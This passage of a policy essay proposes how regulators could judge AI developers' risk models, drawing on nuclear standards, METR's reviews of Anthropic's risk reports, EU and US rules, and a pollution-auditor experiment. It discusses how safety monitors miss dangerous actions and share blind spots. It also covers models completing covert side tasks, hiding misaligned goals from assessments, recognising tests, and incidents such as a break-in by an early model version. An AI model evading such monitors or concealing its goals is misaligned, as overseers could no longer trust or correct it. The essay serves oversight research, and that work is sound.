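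Nuclear engineers also count the same event, core damage, and define it in roughly the same way. Core damage comes before nearly all serious harms to the public, though it is not itself such a harm. AI developers could agree on similar events, so that their estimates would at least refer to the same thing. For misalignment, one candidate is an AI system running for more than an hour on computers where its developer can't stop it.

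The main difficulty is finding reviewers who are both qualified and independent. Nobody has ten years of experience with risk models of frontier AI, and many of those who know the most work for the developers or hope to. The workload is manageable. If five developers each released three major AI systems a year, and seven people spent two weeks on each review, the total would be 210 working weeks, or less than the full-time work of five people.

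NEI's draft has special rules for reviewing new methods. One reviewer is not enough, nobody can review a method that they or their immediate manager invented, and approval by the team doesn't count as approval by the regulator. Almost every method in AI risk modelling is new, so these rules would usually apply, and reviews would take longer than the nuclear timetable suggests.

### Six draft requirements

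A regulator can still write a first standard. Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC that where data are scarce, analysts can still use event trees and fault trees to map how accidents might unfold, as long as they state the limits of their knowledge and nobody pushes them to quantify what they can't. An AI standard could start with the same approach and conditions. For each requirement, the table gives a minimum level for comparing safeguards and a higher level for claiming that the total risk is low.

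| Subject | Minimum | For a claim that the total risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Consider every hazard on a published list and give a reason for each one left out | Add scenarios from incidents, near misses and an outside team that has not seen the developer's list |
| The AI system as used | Describe the version, tools and safeguards that the risk model assumes | Prove from records that each safeguard was running, and update the risk model whenever one changes |
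| Parameters | Give a source and a range for each, including those from expert judgment | Use tests of this AI system for the parameters that matter most, and justify the step from test to real world |
| Common causes | List what could defeat several safeguards at once, and assume some shared failures | Test the safeguards together, against an attacker who knows how they work |
| Human response | State who would notice a problem, whom they would tell and how long it would take | Measure this in unannounced drills |
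| Uncertainty | Name the assumptions that affect the result most | Vary them together and report the smallest change that would reverse the conclusion |

The requirement on common causes shows how a reviewer could use the table. Suppose a developer has two monitors, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions, and claims that only 1% get past both. If the monitors run on the same AI system, they probably have some blind spots in common. If a fifth of each monitor's misses are shared, the figure is:

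0.08² + 0.02 = 2.6%

A developer that multiplied the two monitors' 10% miss rates without comment would not meet even the minimum requirement. A developer that assumed some fraction of the misses was shared would meet it, and could compare this pair of monitors with another. To support a claim about total risk, the developer would have to run both monitors on the same attacks and count how many got past both.

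Developers may write their risk reports to satisfy the table, but this would often be an improvement, since they can't meet the requirement on drills without holding some. A passing grade could also give the public false confidence, a danger that the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary illustrates. The regulator should therefore publish the grade for each requirement, along with any open findings, instead of a single pass. It should also add requirements when incidents reveal a gap, as nuclear regulators did with external hazards.

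The wording of the grading criteria would need a trial before any model release depended on it. The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200 for trial use in February 2004 and began its five test reviews that June. An AI regulator could ask a few developers for an existing risk report, have two teams grade each one separately, and ask the teams to explain any differences. In the NRC's test, grades usually differed because documents were missing or reviewers read the same sentence differently, and a regulator can fix both problems fairly easily.

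## How outside reviewers have judged AI developers' risk reports

AI has no counterpart to the nuclear standard, but one outside reviewer has asked similar questions about several risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published five reviews of Anthropic's reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed every time that the risk was low or very low, but it was much less satisfied with Anthropic's arguments and twice judged them inadequate.

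### How METR grades a claim

The first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), splits the report into its main claims and asks three questions about each. For adequacy of information, it asks whether Anthropic presents its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill. For analytical rigor, it asks whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is realistic about the strength of its evidence. Finally, it asks whether METR agrees with the claim, given the evidence in the report and anything else METR knows.

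METR also grades every fault it finds:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor issue | Very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion |
| Significant issue | Adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion |
| Critical issue | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

For example, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the information sufficient and "mostly" agreed with the claim, but recorded a significant issue with the rigor. It objected that Anthropic had not specified how complex a task had to be, and it did not think the claim held for simple reasoning. One of the minor issues was that Anthropic had treated Opus 4's weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI system to break its own rules, as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two are largely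 unrelated.

A regulator who adopts this grid should change the definition of a critical issue. Under METR's definition, an issue is critical only if it is likely to change the reviewer's mind about the conclusion. Reviewers who already believe from other evidence that the risk is low will rarely find a critical issue, however bad the argument is. It would be better to call an issue critical if it leaves the conclusion unsupported by the developer's own evidence.

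An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. At least 11 of the original 23 had disappeared, and some of the final 12 were new. Anthropic had dealt with some issues by changing its report and with others by answering METR privately. The totals don't show how many it handled each way, but only changes to the report help other readers. Nuclear plant owners, by contrast, have to document how they fixed each finding before it can be closed.

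METR later made this clearer. Its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, marks the issues that private correspondence resolved or made less serious. One issue concerned Anthropic's scan of its training tasks, which checked whether they rewarded an AI system for seeking power. METR lowered this issue from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more of the results. It still noted that the scan had failed on 4% of the training environments, which Anthropic had then given a basic manual check.

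Opus 4.6 did worryingly well on a test of whether an AI system can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Regulators should respond in the same way when a developer corrects a mistake and the correction makes its model look safer.

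### Opus 4.6 and the weeks without an incident

Anthropic based its case for Opus 4.6 on four general claims. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but gave the claims mixed grades.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
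| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

Agreement with the second claim means little without the third, because an assessment would also find no evidence if the AI system could deceive it. METR was uncertain about the third claim mainly because AI systems can recognise artificial tests. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, so METR thought there might be more that nobody had found.

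METR also objected to Anthropic's main evidence for the limits on what Opus 4.6 could do, a small survey of Anthropic's own employees. METR did not expect such a survey to catch dangerous abilities reliably as they emerged. If a company asks 20 employees whether an AI system can do a colleague's job and none says yes, as many as 14% of all staff could still say yes if asked, and they might be the people who use the system most skilfully.

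METR admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability. This is evidence, but nobody has it before a release, so it can't justify the decision to release. Its strength also depends on how many incidents people notice. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would cause a serious incident in its first weeks 40% of the time. If no incident is reported in those weeks, the reviewer's estimate should fall to 6.3% if people notice every incident, but only to 8.2% if they notice half.

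Opus 4.6 is a good example of this problem. In January, before METR's review, an early version of the system was involved in the break-in that Anthropic discovered only in August. The break-in happened during a test, not in public use, so METR's description of a quiet release was accurate. But METR had to judge the system without knowing about one of the most relevant things it had done.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

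In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker system automating R&D was very low. METR agreed, but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

Much of the argument again relied on a staff survey. METR considered the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

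A reviewer can agree with a risk report's conclusion and still find fault with its reasoning. Similarly, an engineer who has tested a bridge with heavy lorries can be confident that it will hold, and still point out that the designer's calculations are wrong. But that test won't show whether the designer's next bridge will hold if it is based on the same calculations.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it. This objection did not change METR's verdict in May, but by November acceleration was the main subject of two METR publications. A regulator that had recorded only METR's agreement in May would have missed the warning that mattered most for the next report.

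A regulator who receives such a review should therefore record both whether the developer's evidence supports the conclusion and whether the reviewer believes the conclusion on all the evidence. If the reviewer believes the conclusion but the developer's evidence doesn't support it, the regulator needs to know what other evidence the reviewer used and how long it will remain valid. For example, METR's tests of Opus 4.6 reveal little about a more capable successor. The regulator should then accept the conclusion only for the AI systems that the reviewer's evidence covers, and ask the developer to repair the argument before using it again.

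A revision may not be enough to fix a poorly supported risk report. Anthropic proposed changes to its February report after seeing METR's criticisms, and METR published a second review that covered them. That review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

A series of agreements between a developer and its reviewers should not count as proof that the developer's methods work. In the first three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk as "very low". A developer that wrote "very low" on every report without any analysis would have had the same record of agreement. Similarly, a bank's years in the green zone before 2007 revealed little about how its model would perform in a crisis. A regulator needs to know whether the developer's methods would produce a higher rating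 for a dangerous AI system, and only the reviewers' criticism of the developer's argument addresses that.

### The August 2026 report

In October, METR's Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the AI systems' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

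An agreement based on limited capabilities no longer holds once capabilities grow. METR had already published an evaluation of a newer system, Mythos 5.1, seven weeks before this review came out. If safeguards had been the main reason for a low rating, they might have protected against the newer system too. A regulator could ask the reviewer to name the test results at which limited capabilities would no longer justify the rating, and treat the rating as void once an AI system reaches them.

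METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on November 5. METR agreed that the AI systems Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern whether AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators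 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 1.97 and it is 90% sure that the true factor lies between 1.3 and 3. The chance that the factor exceeds 2 is then about 48%, and an early warning should come before the chance is that high. If the developer had to act once there was a 10% chance of having passed 2, it would have to act at a best estimate of about 1.44, given the same relative uncertainty. A regulator should therefore set both the threshold and how likely it must be that the threshold has been passed before the developer has to act. Otherwise the developer could choose after the fact whether its best estimate or its upper limit counts.

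On the same day, METR published a separate study of the acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on it thought that Anthropic was improving its AI systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main statistical analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval accounted only for errors in each system's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

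METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace doubled, AI alone raised it by a factor of 1.8. A doubling would therefore meet a threshold of 2 if the threshold counts the whole acceleration, but not if it counts only AI's part. In informal polls, however, employees said on average that the best internal system made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight because a faster researcher may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

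### What reviewers could see and what they could publish

The terms of these reviews varied as much as the verdicts.

| Publication | METR's access | Limits on what METR published |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Unredacted report and internal review, written answers, interviews | Some of Anthropic's answers stayed private |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redacted passages had little influence on the conclusions |
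| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days of testing | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither |
| November 2026, acceleration | Internal metrics, scores of unreleased systems and interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

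In 2025, METR began its review of Anthropic's risk report by asking the company to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. It then followed up on points such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. The checklist takes little work and is easy to copy. It also makes a developer responsible for specific statements that a regulator can later check against the facts.

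METR judged Anthropic's redactions of its own report by four criteria: what kind of material they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the 2025 redactions justified, but it asked Anthropic to summarise some withheld information on how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier systems, and Anthropic added a description.

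The public version of the Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, and METR corrected the stated reasons for two. Anthropic had withheld one passage as intellectual property, but METR described it as commercially sensitive information. Anthropic had withheld another for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. Such corrections help because readers are likely to accept public safety as a reason more readily than a company's own interests. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the report, so readers can also see what changed between them.

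The September evaluation was less independent. METR (2026) disclosed that it had written the first draft under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text. The text appeared in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.1. METR approved the final text, but a reader can't know what METR would have written alone. A regulator should treat such a text as a joint statement.

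METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

Anthropic had the strongest formal rights over the October review and used none of them. Its restraint is less significant because the reviewers had seen only the risk report and had little confidential information to reveal. For the November review they had seen far more, and most of the best evidence stayed hidden. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, and a better one is how much of the evidence behind the conclusion an outsider can examine.

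Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Hiding such evidence is especially problematic because another expert might have interpreted it differently. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

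### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

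*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives more of the terms. The team's access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its AI systems. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

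These terms are better than those for the two November publications, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. How much better they are depends on the exact wording of the categories. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and a study of how fast AI research is moving can hardly avoid discussing either. A regulator could test the new terms by asking METR which of the November redactions would have been allowed under them.

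OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Having four assessors makes OpenAI's arrangement less dependent on one group's opinions. But if each assessor sees only its own area, they may all miss a danger that falls between two areas. Someone should therefore be responsible for comparing the four scopes with a full list of dangers. Anthropic also works with several evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Delays matter more than they would in banking, because a developer may replace an AI system before the assessment of it appears.

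### Is METR independent enough?

A month before the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding evaluators such as METR and made the comparison with banking. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. Bank examiners work for a government, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic invited METR and could ask it to leave, which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

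Gyges also points to METR's personal and financial ties to AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR refuses cash payments from AI companies but accepts free use of their AI systems for research, and this access is worth a lot of money.

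Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, once supported the organisation from which METR emerged. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funds. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues that METR reviewed in 2025.

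METR's record provides some evidence that it has not been captured. Its agreement that the risk was low is not evidence either way, because an honest reviewer and a captured one could both have agreed. Its criticisms are more informative, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call a risk report "far from adequate". A sceptic could reply that criticism of the reasoning does Anthropic little harm as long as the verdict is still "low". METR's November finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold is harder to dismiss, because it contradicts something the company had told the public. Gyges wrote in September, before either of these reviews and before Anthropic published the new terms.

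Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate AI systems, while Anthropic has thousands. Whether this is a problem depends on the task. Six people are enough to examine a risk report, and a nuclear peer review normally needs only five to eight, but six people could not watch everything the company does. If each read 100 transcripts a day, they would need about 60 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged. An embedded team has to rely on the developer's own AI systems and search tools for such work, so it should first test those tools on planted cases.

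Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that uses Anthropic's laptops, offices and tools may not meet the operational condition. A regulator could reduce doubts about METR's independence by asking an accounting firm to check it for conflicts of interest, as Gyges suggests. It could also bar people with close personal ties to a company from reviewing that company's reports, which would be difficult in such a small field but easier than replacing METR.

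### Publishing evidence before auditing claims

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic objection to talk of auditing. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. An auditor checks precise claims against an accepted standard, and Cotra thinks AI developers offer neither. In Cotra's view, their claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore wants developers and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can.

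Publication would have three benefits. Competitors could learn how another company trains or monitors its AI systems in enough detail to try the same methods. Independent scientists, who gain less from fast progress than employees do, could join the debate about standards. And outsiders could more easily spot a weak or overly friendly investigation, which would let them judge the evaluators.

The third benefit partly answers Gyges. If readers can examine the evidence and draw their own conclusions, it matters less who METR's friends are. Cotra says METR's investigation of the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face hack came fairly close to this ideal, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, the November assessment fell far short of it because most of the best evidence was hidden. Readers had to trust METR's judgment, so its independence mattered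 more than before.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. If rapid acceleration is the danger, publishing those details could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is needed for safety.

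A second reviewer could help where publication is impossible. The regulator could choose another qualified team, let it see the unredacted evidence and ask it to reach its own conclusions before reading METR's. If one team concluded that research was moving 1.3 times as fast as before and the other said three times, the public would learn, without seeing any secrets, how much the estimate depends on judgment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in the EconoTimes article that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the question because it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

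## What powers, access and incentives a regulator would need

METR has seen only what AI developers agreed to show it. A regulator with legal powers could demand more, choose the reviewers and act on what they find. Current laws mostly let officials read about a risk model, and none sets up a process for approving one or sending it back.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, describes one way to comply. Developers don't have to sign it, and can show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

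A developer that signs the Code must write scenarios for each risk, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines that phrase, which Jackson and colleagues called undefined, only as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means whatever developers themselves accept as best. The Code requires no particular method and allows a rating such as "moderate" as an estimate, so a developer can comply without giving any numbers.

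In a post from late 2025, Jan and Charbel saw this vagueness as an opportunity. If outside researchers publish better risk models, they raise the state of the art, and the regulator can hold companies to the new level. But the researchers would first have to agree on which methods are better. In 2026, Marta Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, and colleagues reported that there was still no stable scientific consensus. Until there is one, the regulator would do better to publish its own minimum requirements than to wait for researchers to agree on what "state of the art" means.

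By the time an AI system goes on the market, the developer must send a risk report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. Under the Code, the report includes the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, and a detailed justification for accepting the risk. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much like the triggers in a log of assumptions. The developer can redact only what national security law requires.

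The developer does not have to attach the working risk model, with its formula and every input. It must keep records of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing a method, and produce them on request. An official who wanted to run a sensitivity analysis would therefore have to ask for the model.

The developer also decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to add a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer with a poor forecasting record should therefore use a larger margin, but the Code has no formula for calculating it. Independent evaluators appointed by the developer normally have to test the AI system, but nobody outside the company has to review the risk model. If an early search finds no qualified evaluators, the developer can go ahead without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

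The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate AI systems and obtain access to them, order corrective measures, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI systems (full exchange in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

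These powers are strong over an AI system but poorly suited to dealing with a bad risk model. The Code has no step at which the Office approves the risk model, so the Office would usually have to object after release. The Office also has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

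### What American rules add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier system, a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from using their AI systems internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer publishes nothing, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

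The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing an AI system that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027, under a new office in the department that supervises the state's banks.

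The federal framework is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to give the government access to their top AI systems up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced systems until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would satisfy it.

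| Rules | What the regulator sees | Whether it can reject the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Results, estimates and justification without redactions, and more on request | No approval step, but it can order changes, restrict or recall the AI system, and impose fines |
| California | Summaries | No, though the state can sue over missing or misleading statements |
| New York, from 2027 | Published documents similar to California's, and incident reports | No |
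| US federal framework | The AI system itself before release; no public commitment to share the risk model | No formal power, but the government has used export controls to stop a release |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Access to a risk report is of limited use if the people who write and review it benefit from a low estimate. German banks' models understated default risk when a lower figure let the banks hold less capital, and AI developers have a similar motive. They also usually choose their own reviewers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when a regulator stops firms from choosing their own auditors in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

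The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when doing the work properly at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

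The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

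Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but only 41% did when the measurements were repeated. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues could tell that the drop was not due to better auditors joining the scheme, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them.

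The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. This result is less secure than the one on reporting because a few very high readings under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

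Since the experiment tested the four changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors.

### Which parts would work for AI

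**Random assignment** is harder when only a handful of teams can review a risk model. If there are five and two have ties to the developer, the regulator can still choose one of the other three at random, and that team would gain no future business by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client, as is the case in frontier AI. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment among the ideas worth studying, and their workshop participants thought that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. If only one team is qualified, the regulator can at least appoint that team itself and prevent the developer from dismissing it.

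Paying reviewers centrally would be simple. Every large developer could pay a fee into a fund, which the regulator would use to pay reviewers at a rate that covers thorough work. The fund could also cover training for new teams, which would gradually make random assignment easier. Reviewers should also use this money to pay for their use of AI systems, instead of accepting free use as METR does.

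Back-checks are the part that changes most. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and take another reading. Nobody can take a second reading of the chance of catastrophe, and if two honest teams disagree about it, neither has necessarily done anything wrong. But a risk report also contains plain facts, such as whether a filter was running or how many attacks a monitor caught. Suppose a report makes 50 such claims and five are false. If the regulator gives each claim a one in five chance of a check, it will find at least one of the false ones about 67% of the time:

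1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The regulator should pay reviewers for accuracy only where it knows the answer. If reviewers earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they would try to guess what that team would write. A safer way is to plant errors in an invented risk report, pay reviewers for each one they find, and deduct money for false alarms.

The reform in Gujarat also worked because plant owners knew that the regulator acted on bad readings. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the sample. Honest reviews of AI risk models would achieve less if nobody expected the regulator to act on them.

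### What to do with a weak risk model

Bank supervisors can raise the multiplier used to set a bank's capital requirement when its risk model keeps failing backtests. An AI regulator would need a wider choice of responses, because risk models fail for different reasons.

Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe through sabotage. The developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious attempt and a 5% chance that monitoring misses it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit, but the regulator then finds that the 5% is a guess.

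A regulator's mildest response to a flawed risk model is to return it for revision, with a deadline and a description of the missing evidence. This suits faults the developer can fix quickly. But if the AI system stays on sale in the meantime, the developer has little reason to hurry. The regulator could therefore limit which decisions the risk model can be used to support until the revision arrives. For example, it might accept the risk model as support for a release to a few hundred vetted customers, but not for a general release.

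The regulator could also add a safety margin. Multiplying the estimate by three raises it to about 1 in 6,700, which fails. A margin is easy to apply, but it treats good and bad inputs alike, and a developer who expects it can divide its estimate by three beforehand.

A conservative default estimate is more precise, because it replaces only the input that lacks support. The regulator might publish a rule that untested monitoring is assumed to miss 40% of attempts, which would raise the estimate to 1 in 2,500. The developer could then restore its own figure of 1 in 20,000 by testing. If its monitor catches all of 60 realistic planted attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%, which is enough to support that figure. The default has to be worse than what a competent developer could show, or developers would have no reason to run the test. Toxicologists similarly divide a dose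 that was safe for animals by ten, and often by ten again, unless they have better data on humans.

The regulator can also leave the estimate alone and **require stronger safeguards**. Suppose the developer adds a second barrier that misses 20% of the attempts that get past the monitor. Even with the 40% default, the estimate falls to 1 in 12,500, which is within the limit. The 20% has to come from tests on attempts that the monitor missed, since those may be the hardest to catch.

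None of the numerical corrections can fix a missing scenario, because there is no input to replace and a multiplier on the known risks doesn't measure the unknown one. The regulator has to return the risk model to the developer or insist on protections that don't depend on the scenario, such as a slower release.

### Who has to prove what

When evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. In the example, the data may be compatible with both a risk of 1 in 20,000 and a risk of 1 in 2,500. A developer that has to prove the risk is below the limit would then fail, but so would a regulator that has to prove it is above the limit, and in that case the AI system would stay on the market.

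Under the EU's rules, a developer that signs the Code has to justify accepting the risk before release, but the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the Commission needs grounds to intervene. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted developers to produce at least a baseline risk model, which outside evaluators could then validate, challenge or extend with their own information. This makes sense because developers have most of the data and can run the missing tests more cheaply than anyone else.

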